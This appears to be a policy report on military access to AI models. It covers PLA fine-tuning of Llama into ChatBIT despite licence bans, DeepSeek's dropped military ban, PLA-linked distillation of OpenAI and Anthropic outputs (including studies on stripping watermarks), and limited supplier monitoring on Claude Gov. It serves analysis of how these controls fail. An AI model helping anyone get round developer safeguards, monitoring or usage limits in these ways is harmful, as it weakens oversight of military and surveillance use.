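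The requests are evidence of what the PLA wants, but they don't prove that anyone delivered a working system. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons. They did not count the requests in each category because many were too vague or covered several tasks. Other researchers will have trouble checking the work because the requests are no longer online and the study quotes from them without identifying the documents.

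### How well the strategy works

When Kania and Laskai wrote in 2021, the idea that Chinese companies had no choice about helping the military was popular in Washington. Mike Pompeo had repeated Pence's claim about the law while secretary of state, and General Joseph Dunford, while chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had warned that Google's work in China benefited the Chinese military even if its partners there were civilian. On this view, it makes no difference which Chinese organisation receives a technology.

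Kania and Laskai thought such claims treated China's goal as if it had already been achieved. Chinese experts estimated in 2019 that only 2% of China's private high-tech companies did any defence work, mostly in supporting roles, up from under 1% in 2010. Companies that wanted defence work faced slow licensing and secrecy checks. State-owned arms makers protected their monopolies, and most technology companies could make more money elsewhere. China's leaders also kept ordering the removal of barriers between the civilian and defence sectors, which they would not have needed to do if the barriers were gone.

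Later writers have taken the strategy more seriously, including one of the two sceptics. In *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, Kania (2023) told a US congressional commission that the strategy was a consequential part of China's effort to overtake the United States and might matter most in new fields such as AI. In *The Role of Military-Civil Fusion in PLA Strategy*, Lee (2025) argues that it has already sped up the PLA's modernisation. The CSET award data fits this view better than the picture of a closed defence industry. Firms outside the state sector won 61% of the contracts for which they were listed as bidders, and state-owned firms won 63%. But the notices name only the three most competitive bidders, so both figures leave out weaker bids.

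Complaints about bureaucracy also persist. Tang, in *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*, takes the current plan's promise of better "green channels" for civilian technology as a hint that the normal channels are still blocked. The PLA's newspaper admitted in 2019 that progress had slowed or stalled in some regions, and in 2025 officials were still adjusting the certification rules. The *China Bulletin* (2026) of the USCC, which advises Congress on China, adds that local governments have traditionally had some freedom to adapt five-year plans. Tang nevertheless expects the current plan to strengthen the military significantly if the government carries it out, because the government has backed it with more specific regulations than before.

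The sceptics have the stronger argument about China's economy as a whole. Most Chinese technology companies probably do no work for the PLA, and no law makes them. For a joint project, though, the average company matters less than the one most willing to cooperate with the PLA. If 98 out of 100 recipients of a model had nothing to do with the military, the PLA could still get a copy from one of the other two. Kania and Laskai doubt coercion mainly because modern weapons contain tens of thousands of parts from thousands of suppliers, and a government can't produce that kind of collaboration by threats. They accept that it can use threats to obtain a particular invention. A model's weights are such an invention, and they are ready to run.

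The sceptics' evidence matters more if the project offers only hosted access, because a military user would need a civilian account holder to relay every request and response. Licensing rules, secrecy and commercial caution would hinder each exchange.

### Which recipients could stay civilian

A joint project could easily identify and refuse the state-owned arms makers and the Seven Sons, because they are open about their military work. Civilian universities would be much harder to sort, as the Australian ratings show. A project might accept a single laboratory and have its staff sign an undertaking, but it would have no good way to learn what the same people did on defence contracts elsewhere in the university.

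Companies with foreign investors look more promising. When Kania and Laskai wrote, China's rules barred such companies from the licences needed to take full part in military-civil fusion. Companies with many customers abroad also risk losing business if they appear to help the PLA. Neither safeguard is permanent. The security company Qihoo 360 left the New York Stock Exchange and relisted in China, apparently to prove its loyalty, and another company could do the same after receiving the model.

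Hospitals and city governments have less to offer the PLA, so they may be the safest recipients of shared models. The evidence for this is limited because McFaul and colleagues left medical projects out of their data. The PLA also runs hospitals that treat civilians, and the people running a model-sharing project would have to decide whether those count as military.

The project could make access conditional on staying out of defence work and close the account of any recipient that won a PLA contract. An outsider can check company registrations, websites and published award notices, which is how CSET identified PLA suppliers. For a firm whose typical PLA contract is worth $170,000, losing a leading AI model could well cost more than the contract brings in. The threat is weaker against a firm that hopes to move on to larger contracts that the PLA doesn't publish.

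This kind of checking also depends on China continuing to publish contract notices. The government could hide a recipient's military work by classifying the contract or taking down the notice. Even a complete list of contracts would not show which model a supplier had used to build its product, unless the PLA had named one in the specification.

For these reasons, a joint project could offer accounts to selected Chinese hospitals or companies at tolerable risk, but it should assume that the PLA can obtain any weights sent to China. It should also assume that any other member's military can obtain weights sent to that member, whether or not the member has a fusion strategy.

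## Llama and DeepSeek: licence bans on military use

The American company Meta and the Hangzhou-based AI company DeepSeek have both released model weights under licences that banned military use. This kind of civilian-only limit costs developers very little, because they only have to write a clause and don't employ inspectors. Researchers linked to the PLA built a military tool on Meta's model anyway. DeepSeek dropped the ban for its best-known model in January 2025, and PLA units have since asked for its models by name in dozens of procurement notices.

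### ChatBIT

ChatBIT is a chatbot for military intelligence that six Chinese researchers described in a 2024 paper. Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, reported for Reuters that some of the six worked at two institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body, and the others at the Beijing Institute of Technology and Minzu University. The researchers wanted a tool that could process intelligence and answer questions from people planning operations. They hoped to try it later in strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions.

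They started with a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama. Pomfret and Pang called it Llama 2, but they gave its release date as February 2023, when the first Llama came out. Another version of the Reuters story refers only to "an earlier Llama 13B". Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement*, which came with the first Llama, allowed only non-commercial research. It prohibited the use of Llama, anything built on it, or any data produced with it for "military purposes".

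Reuters quoted a different clause, from Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy*, which prohibits uses related to "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". An army could argue that this clause doesn't cover payroll, because it appears in a list of activities that "present a risk of death or bodily harm", but ChatBIT would have breached either clause.

The researchers fine-tuned the model on 100,000 records of military dialogue. Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, called that "a drop in the ocean" next to the trillions of tokens used to train most models. Her comparison mixes two stages of training. Llama had already learned from about a trillion tokens at Meta's expense, and the researchers only had to add the military material. If each record was 1,000 tokens long, one pass through all of them would take

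6 × (13 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10⁸) ≈ 7.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP,

or about one ten-thousandth of the computing in the original training. A single chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second could finish in five and a half hours. EdgeRunner used sixteen times as many records for its own military model, so ChatBIT was a small project, but it was large enough to change how a model answers.

Sunny Cheung (2024) reports in *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* that ChatBIT beat Vicuna-13B, a general chatbot built on the same Llama model, on BLEU and ROUGE, two automatic measures of how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer. When the researchers asked about the US Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT described its work correctly and Vicuna did not. Vicuna had reportedly reached about 90% of GPT-4's performance, but on a different test, and that figure does not measure ChatBIT.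 Beating a small chatbot with no military training is a modest result, especially on tests where familiar phrasing raises the score.

Accounts also differ on how ready the researchers thought their tool was. Cheung reads the paper as arguing that ChatBIT could be deployed for military question answering and operational support. According to Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes*, a study of AI in Chinese military intelligence, the researchers warned that current language models invent too much to be used directly for intelligence from public sources. Pomfret and Pang could not establish whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service.

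Outsiders learned about ChatBIT because its creators published their work. Reuters and the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute where Cheung works, reported on it on 1 November 2024, about twenty months after Meta released the Llama model.

There were other cases besides ChatBIT. Cheung found a paper by staff of AVIC, the state aircraft maker, who used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar in simulated air combat. They reported scores 25 to 31% higher with Llama 2 than without it. Staff at Norinco, a state arms maker, were exploring Llama 2 for simulated troops in war games.

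### Meta's response and its exemption for US forces

Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any PLA use of the company's models was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Under the first Llama licence, a breach automatically ends the user's permission, so the researchers lost the right to use Llama but kept their copy. There is no public sign that Meta sued anyone. International bodies did not take up the case either, and RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, complained in 2025 that ChatBIT had received too little scrutiny in talks on AI governance.

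Meta also played down the damage. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2024), it called one outdated version of Llama "irrelevant" because Chinese companies were releasing open models at least as fast as American ones. Within three months, the PLA could download a much stronger Chinese model with no military ban, which supported Meta's argument. But the ChatBIT researchers had chosen Llama over the Chinese models available to them, so it presumably offered some advantage at the time.

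Days after the Reuters report, Meta opened Llama to US defence and national security agencies and their contractors. Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, announced the change in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* and named Lockheed Martin, Anduril and Palantir among the partners. Oracle was using Llama to condense aircraft maintenance documents. Clegg argued that some country's open models would become the world standard and that it would be better if they were American.

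Gizmodo pointed out that the announcement departed from Meta's own use policy. Meta kept the policy for everyone else, and its 2025 *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* still prohibits military use in the same words. With the exemption in place, Meta's rule barred military use only by armies that Meta had not approved.

A joint project would face the same pressure from several governments, whereas Meta had only one home government to satisfy. Each member has its own armed forces and could ask for an exemption on the grounds Clegg gave.

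### DeepSeek's ban and its removal

DeepSeek (2023) included a broader ban in its October licence. Users had to agree not to use the model or its derivatives "For military use in any way". Derivatives included new models trained on DeepSeek's outputs. Anyone who passed on a copy had to include the same restrictions in their agreement with the recipient.

The means of enforcement were much weaker. DeepSeek reserved the right to restrict forbidden uses "remotely or otherwise", but it had no way to remotely restrict weights running on a computer without a network connection. Unlike Meta's licence, DeepSeek's had no clause that ended a user's permission after a breach. Disputes were to go to the courts of DeepSeek's home city under Chinese law.

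When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, its release notice said the model was "now MIT licensed for clear open access". The MIT licence lets anyone use a work for any purpose, provided they keep the copyright notice, so an army unit can use R1 without breaching DeepSeek's licence.

Legaltech News (2025) missed the change and told lawyers in April that R1's trained model still came with a custom licence banning military use, which contradicts DeepSeek's own notice.

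Most published accounts of PLA requests mention DeepSeek without a version number, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a unit wanted a model covered by the old terms. The distinction hardly matters, because since January 2025 any unit has been able to choose R1, which those terms don't cover. The later demand for DeepSeek is therefore poor evidence that armies ignore licences, though it does show that a ban offers little protection when the developer can remove it.

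### Requests for models by name

In 2025, Reuters reviewed hundreds of Chinese papers, patents and procurement records. It saw a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Qwen, Alibaba's family of models. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reported dozens of procurement documents calling for DeepSeek-based tools over six months. Reuters could not verify all of them. Private companies won most of the contracts, which fits CSET's finding for 2023 and 2024 that many of the PLA's AI suppliers are outside the state sector.

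Two CSET researchers, McFaul and Bresnick, have since searched for requests that named particular language models, and published examples in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* in April 2026. Seven months later, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China released a joint report with further examples, which IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarised. The table's three notices from 2025 come from McFaul and Bresnick, and the rest come from the House committees.

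| Date of notice | Models named | What the PLA wanted |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | GLM, from the Beijing company Zhipu | A model on a military office network, with local adaptation |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek and others | A cyber range in Anhui province |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek-70B, Qwen-32B | Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips for electromagnetic and infrared modelling |
| August 2025 | DeepSeek | Translation, document drafting, flight path analysis and image comparison |
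| January 2026 | Qwen, DeepSeek | Servers for an "intelligent command information system" |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax | Software and AI agents on a network without internet access |
| 2 July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Help with medical records and clinical decisions |
| 10 July 2026 | DeepSeek | A cyber range |

A cyber range is a closed set of computers on which staff practise attack and defence. Both cyber range notices require "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The matching words may be standard procurement language, or the second notice may continue the first project, so the notices may not be two independent signs of demand.

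Several of the other requests are for ordinary office or hospital work. DeepSeek's old ban on military use "in any way" would have covered a military hospital's paperwork as well as the cyber range. Because the Llama 2 wording refers to death and bodily harm, a lawyer could argue that it allowed the paperwork.

The House committees have a reason to stress military links, because their Republican chairmen want the US government to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. But the committees cite specific notices, and McFaul and Bresnick had already described similar ones.

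### What a notice, a patent or a paper can prove

A tender shows only what a unit wanted. A company that wins the contract has agreed to build the product but may never deliver it. Reuters could not establish whether all the products in its records existed, and McFaul and Bresnick decline to make comprehensive claims about what the PLA has adopted.

Patents are weaker evidence of use, because an inventor can patent a method without building anything. Beihang University, which does military aviation research, filed one for using DeepSeek to help drone swarms decide how to deal with small, slow aircraft. A research paper at least reports a test, but the people who ran it usually have the most to gain from a good result. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University wrote that their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners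 48 hours. Reuters could not verify the claim.

Vendors have an even clearer reason to exaggerate. *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM*, from the newsletter China: Technosphere, describes Tianji, a military language model that the Xiamen company DataExa launched in 2023 and that can work with DeepSeek. It reports that a PLA theatre command uses Tianji to organise ammunition transport, and that a joint operations centre used it to cut the time from threat assessment to damage assessment to eight seconds. These accounts appear to rest on DataExa's own material. The newsletter also found a procurement document that shows DataExa supplying a platform based on a large model to a customer in Changsha, possibly the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. DataExa therefore probably does sell AI to the armed forces, but readers should treat the eight-second figure as advertising unless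 someone outside the company confirms it.

There is also some evidence of actual use. A senior designer at AVIC's Shenyang institute, who worked on two of China's carrier-based fighters, said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek in its research. In February 2025 Norinco unveiled the P60, a DeepSeek-powered military vehicle that can carry out support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres an hour, though the unveiling does not show that any army unit has received it. Recorded Future judges that the PLA is "likely" using DeepSeek for intelligence work, but bases this on a contractor's claim to have supplied such a tool.

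The House committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. In late 2025, Jamestown called the PLA's adoption "nascent" and found open disagreement among Chinese military experts. Researchers at a PLA artillery academy thought R1 was too large for small unmanned vehicles. The more compact V3 sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. Defence institutes had tested the models on samples too small to give much confidence in the results.

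On this evidence, the PLA has bought tools built on DeepSeek and probably uses some of them for desk work. Procurement records could understate its use, because a unit that already has servers can download an open-weight model for free and install it without publishing a notice. The PLA's procurement platform carries around 25,000 notices a day, and the dozens that mention DeepSeek were published only because somebody wanted to buy hardware or help.

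### Why the bans had no effect

Developers can't see what happens to a model after people download it. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives a civilian example from the House inquiry. The food delivery company DoorDash told investigators that it had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models without paying any of the developers or having a commercial agreement with them. If a large company that answers questions from Congress can do this, an army on a closed network certainly can. The PLA's request of May 2026 required the models to run entirely offline.

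The House Homeland Security Committee notes that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. DeepSeek's old rule that users must pass on the ban on military use when they shared the model depended on every user complying, including any who wanted to sell to an army.

Cheung calls licence restrictions of this kind "paper tigers". If Meta had sued over ChatBIT, its licence would have required the case to be heard in San Mateo County, California. The Academy of Military Science would probably have argued that a foreign state's armed forces were immune from the suit, and it could have ignored a judgment against it. Even a complete victory for Meta would not have deleted the weights from a computer in Beijing.

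For licence disputes, DeepSeek chose courts that have power inside China. But enforcing the ban against the PLA would have meant suing its own country's army, and Chinese companies can expect little help from judges or the press in such a dispute. DeepSeek may also not have wanted to sue. A US State Department spokesperson told Reuters in 2025 that the company had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. Reuters published no proof of this, and DeepSeek did not respond to its questions.

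A developer can give an army permission to use its model even if the licence bans military use. The House committees reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had only "moderate confidence" that the visits showed a channel between the unit and the company, and did not say what the visitors discussed. If Zhipu was cooperating with the unit, no clause in its licence would have prevented it.

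Both developers also changed their positions when it suited them. Meta made an exception for US forces within days of objecting to the PLA's use, and DeepSeek removed its ban. The first Llama licence expressly gave no rights to third parties, so a government worried about ChatBIT could not have enforced the clause in Meta's place.

Licence terms are harder to tighten than to loosen. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. DeepSeek can apply such terms to its next model, but anyone who already has R1 under the MIT licence can keep using it.

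A joint project could avoid part of this problem by writing its civilian-only limit into the agreement between its members. No single member could then waive the limit, and every member would have standing to complain about a breach. The members could still vote to grant exemptions.

### Whom a licence can deter

Licences do influence companies that could be sued for breaking them. Legaltech News advised firms to read the restrictions on AI models closely and to avoid some licences altogether. Its warning about R1 suggests that a cautious company might even obey a ban that the developer has lifted. A contractor with offices, customers and bank accounts in several countries has good reason to ask permission before it sells a product built on another company's model.

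Scale, an American contractor, fine-tuned Defense Llama while Llama's public terms still prohibited military use. It worked with Meta and may have had private permission. If so, it respected the licence by negotiating an exception, which a contractor on good terms with the developer can do but the PLA could not.

This kind of deterrence works best on the users that worry the developer least. Before November 2024, Meta's ban was a real obstacle for an American arms maker that could be sued in California, but almost none for the Academy of Military Science. Many PLA suppliers also have little foreign business to lose. Shanxi 100 Trust, which won one of the largest PLA contracts for DeepSeek tools, appears to earn much of its revenue from defence work and also sells to state-owned finance firms.

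The argument for licences is somewhat better for a joint project than it was for Meta, because the member states' big defence companies often operate in several of those states. If the members agreed to let their courts enforce the licence, a company that sold a targeting system built on the shared model would risk lawsuits in every member state. That could keep the model out of openly marketed weapons. But a defence ministry with its own engineers could still fine-tune a copy in-house, with no product for anyone to notice and no company to sue.

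With hosted access, the project could threaten to close a user's account instead of going to court. But users could still keep the answers they had already received. Reuters' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes PLA-linked researchers who trained their own systems on the outputs of closed American models.

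## Chinese military research using the outputs of closed US models

In July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese military-linked researchers had trained their own systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Both companies keep the weights of their leading models and offer only hosted access, which is the obvious remedy when armies ignore licences. Training on a model's outputs, known as distillation, is still possible because it doesn't require the weights.

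### What the July 2026 review found

Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, who had earlier written about ChatBIT, analysed over 60 of the papers. Reuters verified the literature and found about two dozen more military-linked cases. The total of 80 refers to documents, not to military systems built on American models. The table lists five of the cases.

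| Institution | Model that supplied the outputs | What the smaller model does |
|---|---|---|
| PLA Unit 96941, Beijing | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 | Summarises software code |
| Xidian University and a People's Armed Police laboratory | OpenAI's InstructGPT | Reasons step by step |
| North University of China | Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku | Sorts text for social media monitoring |
| National University of Defense Technology | No US model reported | Analyses video on board a drone |
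| Academy of Military Science | No US model reported | Recognises targets in simulated naval operations |

Reuters describes Unit 96941 as an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit. In *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, Cheung (2026) suggests it may belong to the Rocket Force, which operates China's missiles. The unit's researchers considered outside models unsuitable for classified material, so they had GPT-3.5 summarise software code and trained a domestic model on the summaries. The domestic model could then run entirely inside military networks. The researchers reported no significant difference between the two models' summaries in accuracy, completeness or concision.

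The Xidian team collected eight answers to each question, corrected the weaker ones by hand and reported that this greatly improved the smaller model. One partner was a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force, but Li Ronghan and colleagues (2024) discuss reasoning in general in their abstract and mention no police task. North University, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Claude to write training examples for a text classifier, a tool that a social media company might also want for moderating posts.

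The drone and naval projects are closer to combat. A model small enough to run on a drone can keep helping with navigation and targeting after an enemy cuts the drone's link to its base. But Reuters did not connect either project with an American model. The documented military uses of closed US models were fairly modest text and coding tasks.

There may well be more such experiments that nobody has published. Cheung points out that Chinese journals take one to two years to print a paper, so these experiments used models from 2023 and 2024. He treats them as a minimum estimate of what the PLA can do now.

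The capabilities of US models also reach the PLA indirectly. PLA units ask for DeepSeek by name, and McFaul and Bresnick note that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese laboratories have reportedly distilled US models. If so, a civilian company copies the US model and releases the weights, and an army unit only has to download them. This route may matter more than the military papers, because the unit gets a general-purpose model instead of a tool for one task.

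### What distillation transfers

Toner (2026) explains in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that Google researchers developed the original distillation technique in 2015 for recognising images and speech. In that version, the student model learns to copy the teacher model's probabilities. If the teacher rates a picture as 90% likely to show a truck, 9% a tank and 1% a bicycle, the student is trained to match all three figures, so it also learns that this truck looks more like a tank than a bicycle.

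A customer with hosted access usually receives only the text of an answer, so developers mostly use the teacher model to write training data. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had another OpenAI model translate them, producing 10,750 bilingual examples for training a version of Alibaba's Qwen. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a second Reuters review covering more than 300 documents, describes this as turning outputs into reusable data. The team could keep training on the answers without using OpenAI's models again.

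The most valuable answers include the teacher model's reasoning, the intermediate steps it took to reach a conclusion. Cheung told Reuters that teaching a model the reasoning behind an answer is much harder than teaching it the answer, and that the military-linked researchers wanted the reasoning.

A student model learns mainly about the subjects of the questions its teacher model answered. Thousands of code summaries will teach it to summarise code, but almost nothing about medicine or supply. To copy the teacher's general ability, a developer would need good questions on every subject and a student large enough to learn from all the answers. Toner says distillation can speed up or replace some phases of training but can't be used to steal a whole model. Trevor Koverko of the data company Sapien, quoted in *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems*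 (2026), calls distillation a transfer of "selected capabilities into a cheaper, locally controlled system".

The student model may not acquire the teacher's safeguards, as Anthropic warned when Reuters asked about the papers. If the developer keeps only the teacher's helpful answers, the student is trained on no examples of refusal.

Many military purposes require only one transferred skill. Unit 96941, for example, wanted to generate code summaries on a closed network and reported that it had done so.

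### What the developers had forbidden

Anthropic offers no commercial access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, for national security reasons, according to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* reports that OpenAI also restricts access by location.

OpenAI's policies also prohibit use for national security or intelligence without the company's approval. However, Cheung quotes a version from October 2025, and the researchers may have worked under earlier terms.

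Both companies limit the use of their models' outputs to train competing models. That rule applies more clearly to a Chinese chatbot company than to an army unit, because an internal tool for summarising code doesn't compete with ChatGPT for customers. The limits on country and purpose should have stopped the PLA from using the models.

The terms would be hard to enforce in China. Cheung cites a scholar at Xiangtan University who reviewed the terms of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and found their clauses against distillation practically unenforceable. The scholar argues that copyright protects the way something is expressed, while distillation copies what a model can do, and proposes a Chinese law that would let developers distil foreign models for a set fee, even if the owners object.

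### How the companies and the US government responded

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all published accusations of large-scale distillation in February 2026. Toner reports that Anthropic attributed over 16 million exchanges, from more than 24,000 accounts, to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. In June, Anthropic accused people affiliated with Alibaba of conducting a further 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks.

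The owner of a hosted model can sometimes catch this while it is happening. Anthropic used request metadata to trace one campaign to MiniMax before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to the new model within 24 hours.

The US government took up the companies' complaint. In April, the White House issued a warning, which Axios covered in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). By May, according to Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), both houses of Congress were working on legislation, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had set up a joint mechanism against distillation.

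In September, three US security agencies (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, in a joint advisory. The agencies recommended that developers look for abnormal patterns of use, share what they find with one another and subtly alter the answers their models give to suspected distillers. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic added new technical safeguards in October. By mid-October, the US government had not put the accused companies on the Entity List, its trade blacklist.

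These defences seem to have had some effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported in November that Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, had missed the planned release date of its next flagship model. A single anonymous source familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. However, Z.AI still released a different model that month.

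Defences against industrial-scale copying may do little to stop a small military laboratory. A unit that wants one narrow skill may send no more requests than an ordinary business customer. The Shanghai team's 10,750 examples, for instance, equal about 1/2,700 of the number of exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba.

Investigators can also test a finished model for signs that it was trained on another model's outputs. In tests by a team led from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, responses from Alibaba's Qwen-Max identified it as Claude, and responses from DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its creator. Such responses are suggestive, but a model can also learn them from web pages that quote other chatbots. Some developers add hidden statistical patterns, called watermarks, to their models' outputs, and these can carry over to a model trained on those outputs. Cheung found that researchers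 linked to the PLA's Cyberspace Force had studied how to remove watermarks. All of these tests require access to the suspect model, which outsiders don't have if it runs on a closed military network.

### China's reply

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) responded on 27 July to US officials' threats of sanctions over Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3. It said the American measures "lack factual basis, have no legal grounding, and apply double standards in practice". The ministry argued that Chinese companies had released their models very soon after the American ones, that some Chinese models were ahead in certain skills, and that many US companies had themselves distilled Chinese models. Moonshot denied that it built Kimi K3 by distillation.

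The ministry responded to the September advisory in similar terms. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who called distillation a normal practice and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. Chinese officials seem to have been a little more flexible in private. A US official told Reuters that at talks in Chengdu in July they had said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, though they made no concrete commitments.

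The charge of a double standard is partly fair. Toner told the Senate that major AI companies routinely distil their own models and that academics commonly distil other people's. But it matters whether the developer permits this, and DeepSeek's licence for R1 lets anyone train on its outputs, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the practice.

The American account of the facts also has weaknesses. The three agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' development, but Toner considers it unlikely to be even the main reason they keep up, and Cheung calls its role important but not decisive. The advisory also lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. However, GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, while R1 had been available since January. The agencies may have meant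 later versions of DeepSeek's models.

The evidence for the military cases is firmer because the researchers described their methods in Chinese journals. The ministry's replies addressed companies, not those papers, and neither the PLA nor the foreign ministry answered Reuters' questions about them. PLA researchers also worry that their own models could be copied in the same way. In January 2026, a team at the Army Engineering University proposed defences against an opponent who reconstructs a model's abilities from its outputs.

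### What hosted access would still give the owner

The Chinese researchers got useful outputs from services they were not supposed to have access to. A member country of a joint project could do this much more easily, because its ministries would have legitimate accounts and good reasons to send many requests. A civil servant could save the answers and pass them to the defence ministry, which could then train a model on them for its own tasks without ever opening an account.

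The project would at least have logs. The logs alone would seldom be enough to identify a military purpose, but given another clue, such as a published paper or a product at an arms fair, the project could search them for the account that had requested matching answers.

The US agencies recommend altering the answers given to suspicious accounts, but this would be risky for a project that serves hospitals. Toner warns that measures against distillation are likely to flag legitimate users as well. A hospital flagged by mistake might get worse medical advice without knowing it.

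Closing an account stops the member from collecting more answers, so the copy stays as it is while the project's model improves. When Unit 96941 published its results in 2025, OpenAI had long since replaced GPT-3.5 with better models. To keep up, a member would have to collect new answers after every release, and the project would have another chance to notice each time. If the project had handed over the weights instead, the defence ministry could have used the model's full abilities from the first day, and the project could not have cut off access by closing an account.

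## US defence adoption of commercial models and the Anthropic dispute

The United States has no equivalent of China's military-civil fusion strategy, yet its armed forces use general-purpose models from several leading American AI companies, which changed their own rules to allow it. Anthropic also took on defence work but kept two prohibitions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In 2026 the Pentagon tried to punish Anthropic for keeping them, and the company sued. The court papers show in unusual detail how little control a supplier has once its model is running on a military network.

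### How OpenAI and Google dropped their bans

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned the use of its models for "military and warfare". The company then removed those words, as The Intercept reported at the time. Customers still could not use the models to develop weapons or hurt people, but an army could use them for other work. OpenAI said that some national security projects fitted its mission, and mentioned its work with DARPA on tools for securing important software.

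In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew its contract and published AI principles that ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance. It removed both restrictions in February 2025. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, two of its senior executives, wrote that democracies should lead AI development, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that supports national security.

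Meta had opened Llama to US defence agencies three months earlier. No law compelled any of the three companies to change its rules. China's government set up funds, joint laboratories and procurement platforms to bring civilian AI to the PLA, while the US government mostly needed only to be willing to buy.

### GenAI.mil and "any lawful use"

In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a service that gives its staff access to commercial models for unclassified work. The service launched with Google's Gemini, and the Pentagon soon announced it would add models from xAI and OpenAI. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said at the launch that staff could use it to do research, format documents and analyse video or images. Hale's figure of 1.5 million users is about half of the department's roughly three million military and civilian staff.

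On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes this memorandum and the dispute that followed. (The court calls the Pentagon the Department of War, a name the Department of Defense now also uses.)

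Under this standard, a supplier cannot add limits beyond those in the customer's national law. Government lawyers are the first to interpret that law, often in private, and the legislature can change it after the parties have signed. A joint project could not combine this standard with a civilian-only limit, because most of what an army does is lawful and would therefore be allowed.

### What changes on a military network

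US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of Claude versions for national security customers. It obtained them through other companies' platforms. Before Anthropic could support classified projects, a Pentagon security agency vetted the company for 18 months and granted it a Top Secret clearance. The government separately approved Claude for sensitive unclassified work in the cloud.

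Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new Claude model before anyone uses it in operations. They give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its behaviour with baseline results and human answers. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests.

Some of the safeguards also differ between Claude Gov and the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic protects the commercial version in three ways: it trains the model to behave well, runs software that can detect harmful activity and sometimes stop it, and requires customers to accept a usage policy. On Claude Gov, the monitoring software records a risk score for each prompt but can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the scores.

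The usage policy for Pentagon work was also looser. By January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency, had more trouble with refusals in 2025 because it used the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic and its partners then worked to give the agency suitable access.

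A general-purpose model remains the same kind of technology when it moves to a military network. It can do military work without fine-tuning, though some customers, such as EdgeRunner, have fine-tuned one for defence. The model is static once installed, so Anthropic can't patch it like ordinary software. It would have to train a replacement, and the Pentagon decides when to install one.

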